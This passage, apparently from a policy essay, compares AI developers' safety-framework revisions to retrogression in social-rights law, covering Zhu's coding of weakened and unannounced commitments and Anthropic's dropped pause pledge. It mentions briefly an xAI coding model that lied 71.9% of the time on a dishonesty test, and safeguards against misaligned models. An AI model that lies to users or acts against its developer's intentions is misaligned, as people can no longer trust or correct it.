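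In later cases, the Court relied on a different principle, the right to the minimum needed for a dignified existence. In 2002, parliament voted to replace the guaranteed minimum income with a new benefit that started at age 25 instead of 18. Miranda and Alexandrino (2014), in *Grandes decisões dos Tribunais Constitucionais Europeus*, list the ban on retrogression among the topics of the ruling. But the Court based its decision on the right to a dignified minimum, according to Ribeiro and Gil (2016), in *Prestaciones sociales y ciudadanía*, a report by a judge of the Court and an adviser to its judges. The Court ruled before the law took effect, so the law had not yet cost anyone between 18 and 24 the benefit. In 2013, during Portugal's austerity programme, the Court relied on the same principle to strike down a 5 or 6 per cent charge on sickness and unemployment benefits.

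*O princípio da vedação ao retrocesso social*, a Brazilian article on these rulings, argues that the crisis of 2010 and 2011 led the Court to give up a rigid ban on backward steps. On that reading, even a court with the power to annul laws found it hard to defend every level of protection the country had reached, so it defended a minimum instead. A government can then cut a generous benefit substantially before the Court steps in, and the Committee's own minimum core already covers the cuts that do reach the minimum.

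### When the presumption restrains a government

| Backward step | Who challenged it | Who examined it | Time until decision | What happened to the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal's repeal of its health service law, 1982 | The President | Constitutional Court | About two years | The Court struck it down |
| Madrid's housing sale, 2013 | A tenant | Madrid administrative court | Nearly five years | The court annulled it, and 1,721 homes came back |
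| The same sale | An evicted family | The Committee | Nearly four years | The Committee criticised it but did not ask Spain to reverse it |
| Ireland's austerity, from 2008 | Nobody; it came up in a routine review | The Committee | Seven years | The Committee recommended phasing it out |

A few cases cannot prove a general rule, but they suggest what the presumption needs in order to work. Somebody has to bring a challenge, because a routine review covers too much in too little time. The step has to leave a record, as the 1982 decree and the 2013 sale did but a slow decline in services may not. The examiner has to be able to undo the step or impose consequences for it. Speed also matters, because some damage becomes permanent while a case is pending. The Madrid court, for example, could not recover the homes that the company had already resold. Where these conditions are missing, the presumption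 mostly produces criticism, often of a policy that has already ended.

Defenders of the system can reply that criticism sometimes changes policy, and that a government may decide against a cut if it expects to have to explain it. Some evidence supports the first point. In *I.D.G. v Spain* (2015), a woman learned too late that her lender was foreclosing on her home, because the court had notified her only by a public posting. The Committee recommended changes to Spain's foreclosure procedures. It later found Spain's implementation largely satisfactory and closed the case (CESCR, *Follow-up progress report on individual communications*, 2020). After the Committee decided in favor of an unpaid domestic worker in Ecuador who had been refused a pension, the government offered her $272 a month and $2,500 in compensation. She considered both amounts too low.

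These are real results, and the Committee got them even though it cannot force states to comply. But the remedies were fairly cheap and specific, and neither required a government to restore a programme it had chosen to cut. Spain's response to the broader recommendations in *Ben Djazia* was much weaker.

Whether the presumption deters governments from making cuts is harder to test, because a cut that a government quietly drops leaves little evidence. The deterrent is probably weak where the Committee does not ask for a justification, or where a government can ignore the question, as Greece and Portugal did. It should be stronger where a complainant can bring a case, since Spain lost *Ben Djazia* largely because it had not explained itself. To deter AI developers from weakening their safety commitments, a duty to explain revisions would similarly need someone who can demand the explanation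 and a consequence for failing to give one.

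## What counts as weakening a safety commitment, and how much of it goes unannounced

In the housing example, the tenants' association could prove that the state had stepped back by comparing two laws. A critic of an AI developer can compare two versions of a safety framework, but this is rarely as simple as comparing 400 euros with 200. Developers move sections, rename risk levels, and tighten one sentence while loosening the next. The argument's first premise is that someone can still distinguish a weakened commitment from a reworded one. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhu, who compared successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment.

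### Six ways to change a commitment

Zhu defines a commitment as any sentence in which a developer undertakes to do something, even if the verb is "may" rather than "must". Descriptions of present practice, such as "we test every model", count as full-strength commitments because policy documents often state standing obligations that way. A change is material if it alters at least one of six features. The disclosure example below is invented, and the others come from Zhu's collection.

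| Feature | What a weakening does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers fewer models, risks or activities | Meta deleted "match or" from its scope statement, leaving out models that only match the most capable ones |
| Threshold or trigger | Makes the duty arise later or less often | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve |
| Actor | Removes someone, often an outsider | xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards to test them |
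| Strength | Softens the verb | A safety case that "will be updated" became one that "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Disclosure | Tells fewer people, or tells them less | A developer that published its test results now publishes a summary |
| Consequence | Requires less after a bad result | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" |

Zhu ranks the strength of a commitment on a ladder with four rungs. "Must", "will" and the plain present tense are at the top, followed by "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". A commitment that moves down a rung has weakened even if every other word stays the same. Zhu rejected the simpler method of looking only at the verbs because changes of scope, actor and consequence make up most of the material changes.

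Dropping an item from a list is a material change if the original wording guaranteed that item. If a developer promises to test for several dangers "including" cyberattacks and later drops cyberattacks from the list, the change is material. If the first version mentioned cyberattacks only "for example", dropping them is not material. Renumbering, correcting typos and rewording at the same strength don't count either.

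These tests measure how much a text requires of the developer, and there can be good reasons for requiring less. Microsoft may lose nothing by discussing its framework once a year. Under the Committee's order of proof, the critic needs to show only that the measure is a backward step, and the developer gives its reasons afterward.

### When the direction is disputed

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause on what it calls marginal risk. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly" its own required safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that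 OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk", and that the update split experts on AI safety and security.

Adopting the clause changed OpenAI's text whether or not a rival ever releases anything, so did OpenAI step back at that point, or would it do so only by using the clause? Suppose a parliament amends the 400-euro housing subsidy so that a minister may reduce it whenever a neighbouring country pays less. Tenants still receive the full amount that day, but the guarantee now has an exception. The amendment is therefore normative retrogression from the moment it is adopted. If the minister then cuts the payment, empirical retrogression follows. Zhu likewise codes OpenAI's clause as a weakened consequence from the day it appeared.

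This seems right, but it means that if OpenAI ever uses the clause, a comparison of versions will show no change, because the permission has been in the text since 2025. A rule that applied only to revisions would allow only one review of the clause, when OpenAI added it, before anyone knew which rival or danger was involved. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment publicly partly fills this gap, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions.

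The clause also ties the lowest permitted level of protection to the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50. OpenAI could drop to 60 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk may rule out so large a drop, but OpenAI would apply it in a world the rival had already made more dangerous. There is a serious argument for the clause, which is that strict safeguards protect few people once anyone can get the same help elsewhere, but it bears on whether a weakening is justified. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, published five months later, also lets risk relative to competitors inform decisions about deployment, which version 2.0 did not.

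DeepMind's change to its threshold for models that speed up AI research raises a different difficulty, because it partly made the threshold less precise. In version 2.0, a model reached the first level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 requires that the model "has been used" this way and that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, DeepMind said it had sharpened its definitions.

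DeepMind could object, using Zhu's own rule for lists, that a figure introduced by "e.g." was only an illustration. It could add that an acceleration of 1.5 times might now count as substantial, which would make the threshold stricter. Both are fair points about the number. But the new wording also drops the fixed period, so the baseline can rise as recent fast years become part of history. It drops the word "can" as well, so read literally, a model now reaches the level only after someone has used it to speed up research, which is late for a warning. Even if DeepMind applies the new definition strictly, outsiders can no longer show that a model has crossed the threshold.

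Even Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which looks like the plainest weakening of all, is open to interpretation. The old entry also required Meta to implement mitigations that would reduce the risk to moderate levels, so perhaps Meta could always have released a high-risk model once mitigations had made it a moderate-risk one. On that reading, the new version mainly adds a demand for strong evidence that the mitigations withstand adversarial attack. Zhu always counts commitments that move in both directions as weakened. Meta's changelog supports the stricter reading of the old text, because it presents the new measure as a replacement for the old one.

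Meta was less open about an earlier edit. In March 2025 it replaced the file of its first framework with a different text under the same version number. The new text deleted "match or" and changed what triggers the ban on release. People who saved the file in February would have had a different baseline from those who saved it in March, under the same name. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced in this way. Most of the differences were trivial, and the only two that Zhu classed as material were in Meta's file.

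xAI once had a number that anyone could check. Its framework of December 2025 accepted a model for deployment if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of how often models lie. In June 2026, xAI replaced this with a general statement that it judges whether each risk is acceptable, allowing for a margin of security. It published no changelog or announcement, and had published none for its three earlier revisions. The old criterion was a poor one, since a model could lie 49 times in 100 and pass. The new one also covers every risk that xAI identifies, where the old one covered only dishonesty. But a poor number still allowed an outsider to catch xAI failing its own test, and Zhu counts its removal as a weakening.

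Developers sometimes move a commitment out of their safety framework and into another document. In its 2025 changelog, OpenAI announced that it would handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour and its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Whether that lowered protection depends on those other documents. When a commitment is missing from a framework, Zhu looks for it in the developer's companion documents. If it survives only there or in a section of recommendations, Zhu classes it as relocated and groups it with the weakenings. This is debatable, because a commitment that moves from a voluntary policy into a document with legal force could bind the developer more tightly. But the wording can become vaguer in the move, as it did when Anthropic moved its security audits to a compliance document in version 3.0 of its framework.

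Identical wording can mean different things in two documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, while the Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same sentence could cover a model in one document but not in the other.

A developer will want critics to judge the document as a whole. Meta's 2026 revision contained 81 material changes, of which 57 added commitments, 13 strengthened existing ones and 11 weakened them. Under the Committee's approach to states, a critic identifies backward steps one measure at a time, and the state can cite its progress elsewhere when it justifies those steps in light of the Covenant rights as a whole. This suggests that Meta would have to explain the 11 weakenings but could cite the other 70 changes in doing so.

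### How Zhu measured silence

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's account of each revision, such as a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit). Only seven developers had issued a second labelled version. Zhu traced 12 of their 19 revisions in full, comparing the versions before and after each one. This produced 710 commitments to classify as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or newly added.

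For each material change, Zhu asked what someone reading only the developer's account would learn. The change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction, partly announced if the account identifies the commitment or its class without saying how it changed, and silent if the account identifies neither. For example, Microsoft's changelog has an item on "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn that the schedule had changed, but not that Microsoft had halved the minimum frequency, so the change is partly announced.

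The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. It has two forms:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to 3.0 shows how the measure works. DeepMind explained the revision in an 863-word post whose title began "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". Zhu found 32 material changes: 8 announced, 11 partly announced and 13 silent. The strict rate is (13 + 11) ÷ 32, or 75%, and the lenient rate is 13 ÷ 32, or 41%. The lost "2x" is one of the 11, because the post mentioned the definitions without indicating that any had become looser.

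Zhu's figures for this pair also make it possible to work out which kinds of change DeepMind announced:

| Kind of change | Announced | Silent or partly announced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Strengthened | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Added | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| All | 8 | 24 | 32 |

A reader who relied on the post could have identified eight changes, all of them strengthenings or additions. DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, was better in most respects. It strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, and its strict rate of 48% was the lowest that Zhu calculated for a revision without a redline. But DeepMind again did not fully announce any of the weakenings.

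### How much went unannounced

Developers gave an account of the changes for eight of the 12 pairs. The other four pairs are xAI's, and they have no rate because there was no account to compare the changes with. Across the eight pairs, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were unannounced on the strict reading, and 118 (30%) on the lenient reading. The two readings differ on 134 changes, about a third of the total, which a developer mentioned only in general terms.

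The length of an account made little difference to how much went unannounced. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was the longest, at more than 14,000 words, but its strict rate was still 67%. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave less unannounced, though eight pairs are too few to establish a pattern. A redline scores zero by definition, since it shows every edit. When Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions as a check, the redline marked all five material changes, but Anthropic did not give the direction of two of them in any document.

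Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Across all 12 pairs, developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 commitments that changed materially, or 75%. This share is inflated because commitments that developers strengthened in some ways and weakened in others count as weakened. Zhu flagged 54 of these mixed changes. Excluding them lowers the share to 70%, and counting them all as strengthenings lowers it to about 58%. The percentages leave out the 173 new commitments, so they don't measure whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

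Developers were also less likely to announce a weakening in full than a strengthening. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were unannounced, against 52% of strengthenings. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if direction made no difference (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears, at 33% against 30% (p = 0.74). Splitting Zhu's totals into all three categories shows why:

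| How the developer treated the change | Weakenings (187) | Strengthenings (54) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30% | 48% |
| Partly announced | 37% | 22% |
| Silent | 33% | 30% |

Developers left weakenings out of their changelogs about as often as strengthenings, but they were more often vague about the weakenings they mentioned. The evidence therefore supports the complaint that changelogs are vague much better than the complaint that developers hide changes. A vague item can still mislead, as "sharpened" did, but a careful reader can learn from it where to look.

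A developer's silence about a change is not evidence that it meant to hide it. Zhu considers an explanation from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the *Challenger* disaster. Specialists in a large organisation each see only their own part of it, so the people who write a changelog list the changes they meant to make and miss the others. Zhu argues that this would leave strengthenings unannounced as often as weakenings, and that the tilt towards unannounced weakenings fits organisations that advertise what they add and are quieter about what they loosen. The lenient result weakens that argument, because the tilt is confined to vague mentions. Zhu also offers an innocent explanation for the vague mentions, which is that whoever writes the changelog may be keener on the new measures.

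### How far to trust the figures

Claude models, made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and checked a sample of the rest. Three repeat runs by the same model disagreed with at least one of Zhu's codes in 249 rows, so Zhu reviewed those rows again, and fresh copies of the model coded them without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Zhu wrote the codebook and had the hypothesis, and no other human independently coded any rows.

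On the sample of 50, the two other models agreed closely with Zhu about whether a change was material and which way it went. They scored at least 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On whether the developer had announced the change, they scored only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, and the gap between 70% and 52% depends on that distinction.

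OpenAI's marginal-risk clause shows how fine that distinction can be. Zhu treats it as announced and cites item 11 of the changelog. But that item describes clarifying OpenAI's focus on marginal risk and "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another developer releases a dangerous system. A reader would be unlikely to guess from this that OpenAI might lower its own safeguards. The announcement OpenAI published with the framework says more plainly that the company "may adjust" its requirements in that case. The two documents together probably do announce the change, but another coder could reasonably conclude that the changelog alone does not.

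The strict rate is more stable than the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Both rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a whole section counts as announced whenever the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. There is no comparable figure for other industries' standards, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

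The coder, Claude, was also made by one of the companies under study, Anthropic, whose revisions supplied 165 of the 392 changes. There is no sign that Claude favoured Anthropic, since the company's two revisions had strict rates of 56% and 67%, close to the average. A human coder with no stake in the result would still be a better check than another Claude model.

For the first premise, agreement on whether a commitment weakened matters more than agreement on whether the change was announced, because a critic has to show the weakening either way. The study is encouraging on this point, since the models' agreement shows that different readers can apply the same written rules consistently. But a court or regulator might not adopt those rules, particularly the one that counts every mixed change as a weakening.

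### Two other assessments

Zhu measured change, whereas most earlier work graded frameworks at a single point in time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework combining the best practice on each criterion from the twelve would have scored 54%.

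These low scores bear on the first premise because it is hard to show that a vague commitment has been weakened. Stelling and colleagues found that every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A developer that promised to pause "as appropriate" can pause less readily next year without changing the text. Developers that made specific commitments, such as DeepMind with its "2x" and xAI with its limit on lying, are the most exposed to a charge of weakening them.

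Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They warned that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation unless developers publish change logs and reasons. Their findings agree with Zhu's, but the two sets of results are not fully independent, since Zhu took some of the examples that anchored the coding from Stelling and colleagues' tables.

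The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was harsher, concluding in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached certain danger levels. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The reviewers called the weakened pledges "moving goalposts" and argued that they had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

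Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades are expert judgments, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check them row by row as they can Zhu's. But the finding on pause pledges does not rest on the reviewers' opinions alone, because at least for OpenAI and Meta, anyone can find the relevant change in the published texts.

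WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols, a charge that the Index's summary does not make. That is mostly wrong for the best-known changes. Meta listed its new rule for high-risk models in its changelog, OpenAI described its marginal-risk clause in its announcement, and Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its pledge to pause. Less conspicuous commitments, such as OpenAI's promise of access for outside researchers, tended to change without notice. DeepMind is the exception among the four companies, since it did not fully announce any of the weakenings in either revision that Zhu traced.

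The Index also graded companies as a whole, so a company could weaken some commitments and still rise in the ranking. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition that criticised it for weakening its commitments. Both judgments may be correct, since Meta also added 57 commitments in April.

### Changes that leave the text alone

A developer can do less for safety without changing the wording of its framework. As with empirical retrogression by a state, this is harder to prove than a change to the text. The evidence consists of test results, staffing decisions and internal messages, most of which the developer does not publish. The developer also usually interprets its own rules, so an apparent breach may lead to a dispute about what the rule meant.

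Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies, describes several such disputes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI published its limit on lying, and a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It had thus departed from the limit in practice about ten months before it removed the number from the text. This was easy to spot only because the limit was a number and the model's score was known.

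The wording of a commitment leaves more room for argument. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classed as High in cybersecurity. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet its framework's standard for safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The company said the wording was ambiguous and the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the wording.

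OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model at the High level in cybersecurity, and it attaches no condition about autonomy to this requirement. The next column of the same table, which describes the risk, does mention long-range autonomy. This gives OpenAI's reading some support, though the reading is strained. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the question before release.

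Outsiders lacked the facts to judge whether Google had kept its commitment. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it shipped an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher took this as a sign that the updated mode had been running on a new model, but only Google could confirm it.

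Comparing versions of a framework can also miss an expected update that never happened. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability, its most dangerous category. No new version had appeared when OpenAI designated Astra Critical in September 2026. OpenAI may not have broken a promise, because "expect" is only on the second rung of the ladder.

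Practice can be stricter than the text as well. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned run of one type, and was adding monitoring throughout development. OpenAI described such measures in separate statements, including *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that month and *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Anyone who compared only the numbered versions of its framework would have missed these measures, and would also have missed any weakening made outside the framework.

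Sometimes outsiders cannot establish even a basic fact, such as whether a safety team still exists. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI had cut its capacity to carry out its safety framework without changing the text. Outsiders cannot settle the question by reading the framework, because it would read the same either way.

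## Whether Anthropic's 2026 revision would pass the justification test

Once a critic has identified a backward step, the Committee's rule requires reasons for it. Developers' changelogs often give too few reasons to examine, but Anthropic is an exception. On 24 February 2026, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped its best-known promise, which was to stop if it could not make its models safe enough. Its account of the change is the longest in Zhu's collection, so this revision is the best available test of whether outsiders can judge a developer's reasons by stated criteria.

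### The promise in version 2.2

The baseline is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which describes itself as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The safeguards come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

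If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use. If the problem was security against theft, it promised that "we will delete model weights", the learned numbers in a trained model. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher steps.

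These clauses covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic had put into effect in May 2025, so by 2026 they had little remaining effect. The text was less detailed for more dangerous models but still demanding. Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each capability threshold before it trained or deployed any model that reached that threshold. At the highest threshold for automated AI research, the text required at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing the model, and Anthropic could not build the model without that security.

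A footnote qualified all of this. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 version of the policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version broadened it.

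### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations still include making a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, and securing the most capable models against state-level theft. But Anthropic now writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The revision also drops the general promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, and the clauses on pausing training and deleting weights.

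A narrower promise to delay remains in an appendix. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation when safeguards are not ready | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | No training or deployment | Delay until the safety case is strong or the lead is gone |
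| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | No training or deployment | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Neither is clear | No training or deployment, unless Anthropic uses the escape clause | No promise to delay |

The last row will probably apply most often, since developers seldom know much about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. As Williams and Freund put it, the old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic might lower, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards that it might raise. This reverses the burden of proof, because version 2.2 let Anthropic relax its safeguards only if it had grounds for believing that a rival was reckless, while version 3.0 requires it to wait only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful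 or far behind.

The thresholds for automated AI research also changed. In version 2.2, the first threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached it, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 keeps only the later threshold, which is based on doubling the speed of progress, and the requirement to write such an explanation is now a recommendation to the industry.

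Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It also kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its procedures.

The main additions are Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The reports also cover models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. If an argument about competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body Anthropic consults on its policy, must approve the report. Outside experts must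 review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not judge its conclusions.

The Roadmap sets targets for improving safeguards, which the policy calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It brings the policy closer to the Covenant by committing Anthropic to "raising the bar over time", much as article 2(1) commits states to progressive realisation. It also has a mild rule against backward steps. Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making the goals less ambitious merely because it cannot meet them, and it must discuss any changes in its Risk Reports. Anthropic therefore adopted a soft version of the rule against backward steps in the same document in which it weakened a firm promise, a change the full rule would have required it to justify.

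### The case for the change

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low, but they could not show that the risks were high either, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and were putting growth and competitiveness first. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

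Anthropic also argues in the policy that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. On this view, if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, went further and argued that the old policy was doing harm. In Williams and Freund's summary of his argument, a company has an incentive not to declare a model dangerous if doing so triggers enormous costs or a pause. Karnofsky reported feeling this pressure inside Anthropic, though he didn't think it had led the company to make unreasonable judgments. He also thought that ambitious but achievable goals lead to more safety work than goals nobody expects to meet.

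Karnofsky's other defence is that Anthropic was always free to amend the policy, and that the escape clause warned readers it might. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people a different impression. This defence answers the charge of breaking a promise well, but it is weaker as a justification for the change. Parliaments can always amend their housing laws too, and the Committee's presumption applies to those lawful changes. Anthropic also did not rely on the escape clause. It changed the policy to prepare for a race with careless rivals, a situation that it said "has not yet arisen".

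Karnofsky objects to the presumption itself. He would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a change is bad because it loosens something. If developers expect trouble whenever they correct a mistake, they will write vaguer policies from the start. A defender of the presumption can reply that it only determines who has to explain a change, and that it is meant to produce long explanations like Karnofsky's.

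### Verdicts from outside

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it. They compare three options. Anthropic could keep the pause commitment and honour it, and fall behind its competitors. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something in return, which they prefer. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

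Williams and Freund still have many worries, including that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible alarm, and that people would not react the same way if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and defended deployment anyway. They also worry that other developers may copy the retreat without copying the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest some firm promises that Anthropic could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

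A harsher complaint is that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding and corrected them only when it wanted to drop the commitment. Some critics say the old commitment was stronger than its defenders now suggest. Version 2.2 partly supports this view, because it states the promise in its opening lines and the exception in footnote 17.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The essay responds to a later proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the same objection applies to version 3.0, under which Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead.

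### Whether careless rivals are like an empty treasury

A state can defend a cut by showing that events beyond its control reduced its resources. Anthropic's central excuse is that its rivals will not stop. If that pressure is comparable to a lack of money, the Committee can consider it under its tests.

There is a fair case that competition is comparable to the resource limits that can excuse a state's backward step. Anthropic does not control its rivals, just as a finance minister does not control the price of oil. The old policy aimed for a low risk of catastrophe, which no single company can achieve while others build similar models. Some of the safeguards are beyond any company's reach. A developer that falls behind may also lose the revenue, staff and advanced models it needs for safety research, which would be a real loss of resources.

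The case against the revision is that version 2.2 required Anthropic to build the safeguards or do without the model, and Anthropic could always do without the model, even if the safeguards were impossible to build. Although RAND's finding is therefore a good reason not to promise the safeguards, it is a poor reason to drop the promise to wait for them.

Waiting would be expensive, but that does not mean Anthropic lacks the means to wait. Suppose a state halves its housing subsidy because neighbouring countries have cut their taxes and it fears losing employers. The state still has the money that year, but has chosen to protect its competitive position. That choice may be wise, but the Committee would want to see the evidence for it.

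Developers also help create the pressure they cite. They compete with one another, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own clauses that take competitors into account. In *Ben Djazia*, Spain could not simply plead a shortage of homes after Madrid had sold thousands of them. Likewise, a developer that pleads a race should have to explain what it has done to speed the race up. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some of them arguing that it pushed the industry closer to using AI models to build better ones.

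The second answer seems stronger to the extent that the excuse describes a choice. But a state may also justify a choice if the alternatives would do more harm to the rights as a whole. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Whether that is true depends on how rivals would respond.

Suppose, for illustration, that six developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5.9%. If one developer pauses and the others don't change, the chance falls to 4.9%. To cancel that benefit, the pause would have to raise the risk from each of the other five to about 1.2%. If the developer that paused had been half as risky as the others, a rise to about 1.1% would be enough.

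So Anthropic would have to show that its absence would make its rivals perhaps a tenth or a fifth more dangerous. Anthropic names two ways this could happen: careless developers would set the pace, and careful ones would do less safety research. It does not estimate the size of either effect in the policy or the announcement. A pause by a leading company might also reduce the danger by persuading governments or rivals to act. Karnofsky doubted this because he expected people to treat a pause without clear proof of danger as a false alarm. The excuse is plausible, but Anthropic has not proved it.

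### The six factors applied

The results below come from applying the Committee's 2007 factors to the public record. A factor is marked "untransferable" if it has no real equivalent for a safety framework.

| Factor | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasonable justification | Met | Informed outsiders largely accept the reasons for dropping the pause |
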